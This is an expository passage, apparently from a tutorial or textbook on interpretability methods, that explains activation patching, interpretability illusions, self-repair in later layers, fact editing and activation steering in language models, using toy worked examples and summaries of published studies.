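The output is 2 − 4 = −2, an effect of 1 (a complete flip), although a has not changed. The inputs differ along v because of b, and v can influence the output because of c. For a direction at an angle θ from b towards c, the effect is sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda call this an interpretability illusion. Their toy network matches this one except for the order of the coordinates and a factor of two in the output. They call a direction like b causally disconnected and a direction like c dormant.

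An automatic search might choose v, although nobody would choose it by hand. Distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2023) uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch produces the predicted output. In the three-coordinate model, the direction with the largest effect is roughly (0.71, 0.44, 0.55). It mixes all three coordinates and has an effect of 2.08, twice that of a.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between the attention heads that pass on the repeated name's position and the copying heads that use it. Earlier work had found that this part contributes little. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect its output.

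The researchers looked for two directions along which a patch would switch the name's position, one in these neurons' activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the score difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 100% makes the scores equal, and a larger one gives the wrong name the higher score.

| Patch at the last token, layer 8 | Reduction in score difference | Answers switched |
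|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its part that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state in the stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its part that affects the copying heads' queries | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction among the neurons has a large effect, but patching all the neurons together makes the model slightly more confident of the right answer. The same happens in the small model, where patching b and c together gives (1, −1, 0) and leaves the output at 2. The direction still had its effect when the researchers tested it on new names, places and sentence patterns, so it wasn't just fitted to its training examples. They could also find such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, which suggests that the effect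 doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

The direction in the stream passed the same tests. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the copying heads' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the stream because every update at a position passes through it. In the stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they found no direction that leaves all later components unaffected.

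### Does the illusion deserve its name?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a good direction can also fail the test of removing its disconnected part.

Their calculation also applies to the three-coordinate model. The axis of a, (1, 0, 0), splits into (0.2, 0, 0.4), which affects the output, and (0.8, 0, −0.4), which doesn't, since 2 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.4 = 0. Patching with only the first part keeps 20% of the effect. The same procedure keeps 40% of the effect of v, so the supposedly illusory direction does better on this test than the axis of a.

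This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov's code does, restores the full effect for both a and v, because both remaining parts point along (1, 0, 2). Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the good direction look even worse. The test therefore cannot identify the good direction in this model, with or without rescaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

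Wu and colleagues also argue that the network may carry the same signal in more than one way. On a positive input, the amount of v in the state is 1/√2 and its weight in the formula is 4/√2, so v contributes 2, which is the whole output, and the contributions of the directions perpendicular to v sum to zero. By this accounting, v carries the signal just as well as a does. Makelov and colleagues accept the point for their toy network, where a rotation gives v the role of a.

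The two groups largely agree on the GPT-2 measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps along the best direction gave the predicted answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time among the neurons. They take the 4% to mean the search found nothing, since their searches on other tasks have reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half the score difference matters even if it rarely switches the answer alone.

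Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the larger GPT2-XL that changed the model's factual answers, for instance so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model give the source's answer, and many directions might do that without representing anything general.

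Researchers still disagree about whether the boundaries between components should decide which description is right. Suppose that b and c belong to a feed-forward layer, while a bypasses it in the stream. Replacing everything in the layer then has no effect, and the simplest description is that the layer plays no part. Makelov and colleagues prefer this description because heads and feed-forward layers seem to do different jobs, and because it would be surprising if signals cancelled almost exactly in every such layer. Wu and colleagues regard the extra directions as facts about how the network works. The result with random weights favours Makelov and colleagues on layer 8, because a direction that exists whatever the weights are is poor evidence of what the layer learned in training.

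More recently, Joshi and colleagues described this kind of problem in terms of causal inference. A patch is evidence of what that edit does on the prompts tested. To claim a unique location, a researcher must also rule out every other hypothesis that predicts the same results. Patches along single directions cannot do this for a and v.

### When later layers make up the difference

A failed patch can mislead too. Removing the three copying heads in GPT-2 small lowered the score difference by only 5%. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how common this is in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. On 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

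For each layer, the researchers compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that score when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

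They found two reasons. When they replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they call the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model showed this backup even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes such backup.

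The second response can happen without a backup component. In the worked example with the words A and B, removing the head also turns off the neuron that opposes it, which offsets 80% of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They found that later parts of the model compensate for many heads in the later layers, but only in part and very unevenly. The compensation for a single head varied greatly from one token to the next and was sometimes larger than the original loss.

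Some of it came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the final state shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every other contribution. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, the score of the correct next token changes by

change in score = (r − 1) · old score + r · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the old score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half the loss disappears without any later head or neuron responding. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they say this figure is best read as a sign that the mechanism exists. They now suspect that many cases of self-repair are side effects of putting a model in an unusual state, though they first assumed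 the repair was deliberate.

A few neurons can account for much of the remaining compensation when a head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last feed-forward layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons opposed the head's contribution before it was removed and opposed it less afterward.

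Layers also often oppose each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reverse what the layer just before them added. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero.

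Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output up or down and measured the response of the next. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output reversed the response in some layers, especially early ones, so the next layer added something similar to what was missing. A patch that replaces a layer's output therefore also changes the next layer's usual correction. They caution that removing or doubling an output takes the model far from its usual states, and that the compensation may have a separate cause. They found no such corrections in GPT-2, which does compensate for lost heads, so the corrections can't fully explain compensation.

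Because of compensation, a small effect shows only that the model can do nearly as well without a component, at least after that kind of replacement. The component may still have contributed to the original output. This may do limited harm in searches for circuits, since Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

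### The choice of damage and measure

The value that replaces a component's output can even reverse a result. Suppose that setting the head's output to zero in the example above shortens the state more, so that r is 1.05 instead of 1.02. The score then changes by 0.75 − 0.525, or about +0.23, and the head seems harmful although it was helping. Rushing and Nanda found this in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where zeroing one head could raise the score of the correct token even when the head had contributed to it. The effect was weaker when they replaced the head's output with its average or with its output on another text.

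The choice between adding noise and using a matched prompt can matter just as much, as the three-coordinate model shows. Take the positive input as the intact run, with state (1, 1, 0) and output 2. A matched prompt with the opposite sentiment gives (−1, −1, 0). Noise might instead change only c and give (1, 1, −1). Both damaged runs have the output −2. The table gives the effect of restoring one coordinate from the intact run:

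| Restored coordinate | Effect after a matched prompt | Effect after noise in c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

Patching from the matched prompt suggests that a matters and c doesn't, while patching in noise suggests the opposite. Both results are correct, because natural differences in the output come from a, but the output also depends on c staying at zero.

In Llama 2 7B, for example, setting the massive activations to zero damaged the model, but setting them to their averages did not. Replacing an activation with a value outside its usual range tests whether the model can do without the usual value, while patching in a value from a matched prompt tests whether the difference between two ordinary values matters.

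The measure matters too, so both choices are part of the claim, as *Causal Interventions*, a set of notes on these methods, puts it. Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) is about these two choices. In the dispute between Makelov and Wu, the same patch reduced the score difference by 46.7% but switched only 4.2% of the answers. On average, GPT-2 small scores the right name about 3.5 above the wrong one, which makes it about 33 times as likely. Reducing that difference by 46.7% leaves the right name about 6 times as likely. Counting only the two names, its probability falls from about 97% to 87%. The patch therefore looks important when measured by score difference, modest by probability, and almost useless by answers switched.

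A percentage can also overstate a patch's effect. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that gives the right name a probability of 0.505. A patch that lowers this to 0.5025 halves the score difference, although the probability has hardly changed.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have often tested whether a fact is stored at a location by editing the model there. After tracing facts to feed-forward layers in the middle of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues changed facts with ROME, a method that edits the output matrix W of one such layer. To change the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome, for example, ROME finds the smallest change to W that makes it map the neuron activity for "Eiffel Tower" to an output that leads to "Rome". A successful edit does not by itself show that W held the original fact.

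Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where tracing locates a fact are a poor guide to the layers where editing works best. Edits can succeed even in layers where tracing indicates the fact is not stored. They consider editing at the traced location a reasonable but incomplete check. Success there does not show that stronger tracing results lead to better edits, that the layer is necessary, or that another layer wouldn't have worked better.

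The three-coordinate model illustrates a possible reason. Tracing gives b an effect of 0. But if an editor changes b's weight from 0 to −4, the formula becomes 2a − 4b + 4c, which outputs −2 for positive inputs and 2 for negative ones, reversing every answer. No change to c's weight could do this, even though c starts with the largest weight, because c is always 0 on ordinary inputs. An edit to the weights needs something that differs between inputs, whether or not the model was using it.

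Makelov and colleagues offer the same explanation for ROME. For edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, they found that removing a single direction from the neuron activations had nearly the same effect as the edit. They scored success on a scale where 0 means no change in the new answer's probability and 1 means that the probability rises to 1. When they dropped the part of each direction that had no effect on the output of the original W, every score fell below 0.001. On this account, the edit makes the layer use information that was already in its neurons, such as which landmark the text mentions, so it can install a new fact whether or not the layer stored the old one.

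The explanation covers only edits that resemble ROME, and the evidence for it comes from one model. The explanation also doesn't show that tracing finds the right layers. Tracing depends on the damage and on compensation, so it could be wrong about where a fact is stored even if editing worked equally well at every layer.

### Which controls help

A researcher can check a direction found by a search by patching the whole component that contains it. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the component has none, the direction may work only because the patch separates signals that normally cancel. Running the same search on a model with random weights shows how often it succeeds when there is nothing to find. The test examples should also involve different names or facts from the training examples.

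Because of compensation, researchers need to measure a component's direct effect as well as the total effect of removing it. A large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign that later layers have responded. Freezing the final normalisation shows how much of the response comes from rescaling, and removing the suspected backup components together with the original one shows how much comes from them. *Causal Interventions* describes the effect of removing a single component as a lower bound on one kind of causal role. This bound can fail because the removal may also make later components work worse, which exaggerates the effect.

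A conclusion about which components matter is more reliable if it holds for several ways of corrupting activations, including replacing them with activations from ordinary prompts. It also helps to report both the score difference and the share of answers that switch. The share of switched answers helps distinguish a small shift in score from a change in behaviour, while the score difference can reveal a component whose effect is too small to switch the answer because other components carry the same signal.

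Before treating a successful edit as evidence that tracing found the right layer, researchers need to make the same edit in layers that tracing did not select. If those edits work just as well, the original edit's success is not evidence that tracing
found the right layer.

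## What does steering show?

A researcher who steers a model prepares the vector in advance and can add it to the states of any prompt. With v for the direction and α for the strength, the edit at the chosen layer is

new state = x + α · v

A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. The researcher also chooses the token positions where the vector is added. Adding it only at the start of the prompt can influence the answer only through attention, while adding it at every new token continues the push for as long as the model writes.

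The strength of a steering push has to suit the length of the state, since each layer normalises its input. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore set the strength as a fraction of that length. At the layers they chose, the state's length was about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Even with this scaling, a push of a tenth of the length disturbed Gemma's predictions about 100 times as much as the other two models', so they used a hundredth for Gemma.

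### Where the vector comes from

A steering vector can be made from a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt so that both had the same number of tokens. At a chosen layer, they subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states position by position, multiplied the result by a strength and added it to the states of a new prompt. Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

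The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share but leaves every difference between them, including unwanted ones. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the difference over many pairs, such as factual and hallucinated answers, and add the result at every position after the user's prompt. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual pairs but keeps any systematic difference between the two groups. If the factual answers also tended to be shorter, for example, the vector would partly represent brevity.

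Other vectors come from readouts. A probe's weights can serve as a steering vector, and so can the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature. A researcher can also train a vector by gradient descent to make the desired texts more probable.

| Source of the vector | What the method optimises or computes |
|---|---|
| One pair of prompts | The difference between two runs |
| Mean difference | The average difference between two groups of examples |
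| Probe weights | How well a score separates the groups |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | How well a few directions rebuild each state |
| Trained vector | The effect on the output |

Only the trained vector is chosen for its effect on the output, so an effect from any of the others is a new finding. The distinction is less clear in practice, because researchers try several layers and strengths and keep the ones that work. Turner and colleagues did this with a vector for the topic of weddings in GPT-2 XL. At layer 6, where the vector worked best, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector already worked at the first layer and became less effective after layer 6.

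### Pushing the three-coordinate model

In the three-coordinate model, where the output is 2a + 4c, the mean difference between positive and negative inputs is (1, 1, 0) − (−1, −1, 0) = (2, 2, 0). Here is what happens to a positive input under four different pushes:

| Vector added to (1, 1, 0) | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2, 0), the mean difference subtracted | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 |
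| (−2, 0, 0), along a | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 |
| (0, −2, 0), along b | (1, −1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 0, −1), along c | (1, 1, −1) | −2 |

Subtracting the mean difference flips the output from 2 to −2, and moving along b does nothing. Both results agree with patching. But adding −1 along c also flips the output, whereas patching c had no effect because c is 0 on every ordinary input. Steering can add differences that don't occur naturally, so it can produce an effect in a way the model normally doesn't.

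A search for effective vectors would even lead toward c, because the shortest vector that flips the output, (−0.4, 0, −0.8), runs mostly along c. Its length is 0.89, compared with 2.83 for the mean difference.

Steering with the mean difference can also push the state outside its usual range, because it adds the same vector whatever the state is. Subtracting (2, 2, 0) from a negative input gives (−3, −3, 0) and an output of −6, which no ordinary input produces. The only effect here is an extreme output, but in a language model such a state could make later layers behave in ways they never do on ordinary text.

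A successful steering experiment is evidence that this vector, at this place and strength, changes behaviour as intended on the prompts tested. To claim that the model itself uses the direction, a researcher also needs evidence that the model's states naturally vary along it and that this variation affects behaviour, which patching tests.

### Strength

A dose-response curve plots the effect of steering against its strength. In the three-coordinate model, subtracting a fraction f of the mean difference from a positive input gives an output of 2 − 4f, so the curve is a straight line. In real models it bends because neurons switch on and off, as in the example with the words A and B, where adding (1, 0) raised B's lead by 3 points and subtracting it changed nothing. A curve should therefore cover both adding and subtracting the vector.

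Normalisation bends the curve too. Take a state of length 10 and add a perpendicular vector of length s. After normalisation, the original content of the state has only 10/√(100 + s²) of its usual size:

| Length of the added vector | Remaining size of the original content |
|---|---|
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 32% |
| 100 | 10% |

A strong enough vector in any direction drowns out what the state held before, including what the prompt asked for.

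Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, measured this trade-off for several kinds of steering vector on Gemma-2 models, using 14 strengths. A language model judged how strongly each answer expressed the intended concept and how well it followed the user's instruction. With every kind of vector, answers followed the instruction less well as strength increased. In the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, expression of the concept rose with strength and then fell, while in the later layer it mostly kept rising. Testing a vector at a single strength can therefore miss that it works, or miss how much it harms instruction-following. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, so a strength that did well only by chance did not count as a success.

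### Random vectors

If adding a large vector in any direction disrupts a model, a change in behaviour after steering may have nothing to do with the direction's supposed meaning. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control to test whether a direction determines the language in which a model answers. For each layer, Srivastav collected states from 20,000 pairs of sentences in two languages and ran principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the states vary most. From the top 150 directions, Srivastav chose the one that best separated the languages. A steering strength of 1 moves a state by the average distance between the two languages along that direction.

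Steering Qwen 3.5-2B at layer 18 with a strength of 5 made it respond to English prompts with text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while random vectors left it at 86.6%. These differences clearly show that the vector's direction matters. The result is weaker for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where random vectors also caused some change of language in the late layers.

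Random vectors are a weak control because, in a state with 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given direction, including those the model uses. The control shows that not every vector of this length switches the language when added. It does not show that this direction is the only one that does, or the one the model normally uses. A mean difference computed from the same states with shuffled labels would be a stronger control, because it lies among the directions in which the states vary.

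A steering strength of 5 moves the state five times as far as the average gap between English and Chinese. Strengths of 2 and 3 worked at other layers, but these still exceed the average gap along the steering direction. The larger push may be necessary because the model also represents language along other directions, which the vector leaves unchanged.

### Side effects on unrelated text

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare vectors at the same side effect instead, which they measure on 200 neutral sentences:

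side effect = average of KL( next-word probabilities without steering, with steering )

They adjust each vector's strength until this average reaches a small fixed value, then measure the vector's effect on the behaviour of interest. This prevents a vector from scoring higher just because it disturbs the model more.

They applied the method to questions on which a model could answer "I don't know". The vector was the mean difference between questions for which none of six answers was correct and questions for which at least one was. They then looked at wrong answers that the model kept changing when asked repeatedly (uncertain errors) and wrong answers that it kept repeating (confident errors). The table gives the increase in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points:

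| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The vector produces far more of these answers than a random vector with the same side effect. It also affects uncertain errors much more than confident ones, but this doesn't show that it responds specifically to uncertainty. Stronger random vectors have the same pattern of effects, probably because almost any perturbation can change an answer the model is unsure of.

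The comparison with random vectors also gives no reason to think that the steering vector helped the models recall facts they knew. For some wrong answers, the model had given the right answer in at least one of five further attempts. Steering corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, while random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These percentages are rough because the groups contained only 33 to 71 questions.

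An average over neutral sentences can still miss damage that appears only on the task, or only after many generated words. Turner and colleagues found that the wedding vector made GPT-2 XL better at predicting sentences about weddings and left its predictions of unrelated sentences largely intact. In another experiment, they steered OPT away from toxic language. Its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Steering Llama 3 raised disfluency much less, from 6.3 to 6.7, but also reduced toxicity less, from 0.114 to 0.108.

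### Why the best detector can be a poor handle

A small calculation shows why steering along a probe's direction can fail even when the probe distinguishes two groups well.

Suppose states have two coordinates, (g, h). On average, g is 1 higher in positive texts than in negative ones and h is the same in both, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so when g is unusually high for reasons unrelated to sentiment, h is usually high too.

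If the states in each group follow a normal distribution, the best linear probe is the Fisher discriminant. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of Σ, the table of variances and covariances within the groups:

Σ = [ 1, 0.8 ; 0.8, 1 ]

probe = Σ⁻¹ · (1, 0) = 2.78 · (1, −0.8)

So the probe computes g − 0.8h. The coordinate h says nothing about sentiment on its own, but it shares most of g's noise, and subtracting it cancels that noise:

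| Score | Average gap between groups | Standard deviation within a group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| g − 0.8h | 1 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

Suppose the later layers use g to set the sentiment of the text and h to set something else, such as its formality. Adding a vector of length 1 along the mean difference raises g by 1. Adding one of the same length along the probe raises g by only 0.78 and lowers h by 0.62, so it changes sentiment less and also changes formality.

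If the later layers instead computed g − 0.8h, the probe would steer better, with an effect of 1.28 compared with 1 for the other vector. The states are identical in both cases, so, as with a and b, we cannot tell from labelled states alone which vector steers better.

Sadeghi and Becker tested which case is closer to real models. They built a series of directions running from the probe to the mean difference:

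direction(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · mean difference

In the example with g and h, this is (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). At λ = 0 it is the best probe, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. For high-dimensional states, estimates of Σ are too inaccurate to use with λ near 0, so in practice the best probe has a larger λ.

They computed these directions for truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA question set, and for sentiment, using Yelp reviews. Probing worked best when λ was about one to three times the average variance of a coordinate, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference itself was a much worse detector, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. When compared at equal side effects, steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance.

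For truthfulness, steering with a direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. This effect was measured by the gap in probability score between the true answer and the highest-scoring false one, so steering could have an effect without changing the model's answer. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. This advantage may have arisen because the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt used 24 words and an added phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

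Across ten depths in each of the three models, the best steering directions lay at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, as predicted. This is a mild prediction, but such consistency is good evidence that the direction that best detects a concept in these models is not the best one for steering it. Most of the pattern also follows if only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The directions near the best probe had a cosine similarity of just 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and pushes along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong for the same side effect, so under this assumption they would change the behaviour less.

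The researchers also carried directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral texts. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the receiving model's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Under the researchers' preset criteria, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. All 12 involve the same three models. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral ones, so some of the loss may come from the maps. The result suggests, but does not establish, that models are more alike in how a property can be detected than in how it can be changed.

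### Comparison with prompts and fine-tuning

A steering vector that works better than a random one may still be a poor way to control a model. AxBench compares steering with asking the model to include a concept and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. It tests 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two sizes of Gemma-2. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

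| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

LoReFT trains small edits to the model's states rather than its weights. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

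In AxBench, the mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the mean difference was a clearly worse detector. The results may differ because Sadeghi and Becker read the state only at the last token, while AxBench combines scores from all tokens of a text. In both studies, detection is a poor guide to steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the sparse-autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

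The comparison may be somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of their features, which tend to cover individual words rather than broader ideas. If a description is wrong, the feature can work as usual and still get a low score. Training a vector directly for its effect did not guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues normally fix the length of their vectors at one, but they found that the vector trained only to steer was hard to use with this constraint.

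Prompting also improved more with model size. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the score for steering with the mean difference stayed near 0.24 on both. Prompting was the better way to get a particular kind of answer from these models. This does not count against steering as a test, since a vector can have a real and specific effect even if it controls the model poorly.

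### Do the methods carry over to other models?

Many steering methods were introduced with results from only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods try to replace examples in a prompt. A model that has seen five words with their antonyms will usually give the antonym of a sixth. To make a function vector, researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads over many such prompts, add up the averages, and add the result to a state in a prompt without examples. A task vector is the whole state from a prompt with examples, and it replaces a state in the new prompt, so strictly speaking this is patching. In both cases, the question is how much of the accuracy with five examples the model recovers without any. The table gives the percentage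 of combinations of model and task that reached each level:

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are on the high side, because they use each combination's best layer. Function vectors worked especially poorly for translation from English into another language. Further training after the initial language modelling tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Task vectors did work reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

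The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with logit-lens predictions from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown, without editing any states. On TruthfulQA it raised the accuracy of the first Llama model from 26% to 32%, but it lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39% and did not change the accuracy of most of the other models. Da Silva and colleagues found that in many models the probabilities of right and wrong answers begin to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to identify the true answer.

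None of these methods adds a mean difference to the stream, so the study does not test how well doing so would carry over between models. Its results do show that a method's success on one or two models is weak evidence that it will work on another, even for the same task.

### Language and personality

The effect of steering on a model's output language can depend heavily on the layer. In Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav found that steering from English to Chinese worked well at layers 17 to 23, while early layers were hard to steer and layer 12 was a bottleneck. Steering from Chinese to English had no such bottleneck. Steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, and from Spanish to English mostly at layers 12 to 17. Steering at the final layer easily changed the language but tended to make the model repeat itself, so a metric that only counted Chinese characters would have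 scored broken text as a success.

Srivastav also tried removing the language direction instead of adding to it. On Chinese prompts, removing it in early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the output at 89%. Removing it at layer 24, the last layer, reduced the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. Steering at layer 18 can change the language even though removing the direction at nearby layers hardly matters, so successful steering at a layer does not show that the behaviour depends on the direction there. The model may also hold the language information along other directions, or later layers may restore it from earlier positions.

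The study describes the steered texts as fluent and preserving the meaning, but it measures only language, repetition and variety of words. The claim about meaning therefore rests on examples, which are mixed. After one English prompt about diabetes research, the unsteered model restated who had made the statement, while the steered Spanish version asked what the user's question was about.

Persona vectors are mean-difference vectors for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure can compute one from only a written description of the trait. The procedure produces two contrasting groups of activations and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, which might undo an unwanted personality change after fine-tuning.

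Researchers have also made vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality traits, ten in total, and combined them by addition. The effects of adding vectors are easiest to predict when the vectors are perpendicular. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 5 units of one also adds 1.5 units along the other, so steering towards one trait can also steer the model somewhat towards another.

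*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also mentions monitoring as a use for persona vectors, which makes the vector a readout. A vector that steers a trait well may not detect it well, because Sadeghi and Becker found that their mean differences steered well but were much worse than the best probes at detection. They did not test personality traits, but someone who wants to both monitor and control a trait should check the two uses separately, and may need two vectors.

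### Choosing where to steer

A model has hundreds of attention heads, and a researcher may want to steer only a few. One way to choose them is to train a probe on each head's output and pick the heads whose probes are most accurate. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) chooses them by patching instead.

They start from pairs of prompts such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?", and record the model's answer to each. They then run the prose prompt with one head's output patched in from the verse prompt, and compute

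score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

Both probabilities are for complete answers, because no single word marks a text as verse. The heads to steer are those with the highest average scores. Scoring the heads takes many runs, but a gradient-based approximation that needs less computation did equally well in tests.

The comparison covers three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, three behaviours, three ways of steering, and many strengths and numbers of heads. A steered answer counted as a success only if a language model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. On average, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. For verse, with mean-difference vectors, the gap was larger:

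| Model | Patching | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| OLMo 13B | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 46% | 15% | 13% |

Here the probes did little better than chance, perhaps because some heads hold the information without affecting the answer, as coordinate b does. It was not certain that patching would help, because Hase and colleagues had found that tracing was a poor guide to where to edit a fact.

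The advantage of choosing heads by patching depends on how one steers. When steering overwrote each head's output with its average on verse prompts instead of adding a difference, heads chosen by probes did better than heads chosen by patching in two models (45% against 20% in Qwen, and 33% against 13% in SOLAR). In some cases, steering all heads at once worked as well as steering a selected few. Choosing places by patching works better on average, but not for every vector and behaviour, and a precise choice may be unnecessary.

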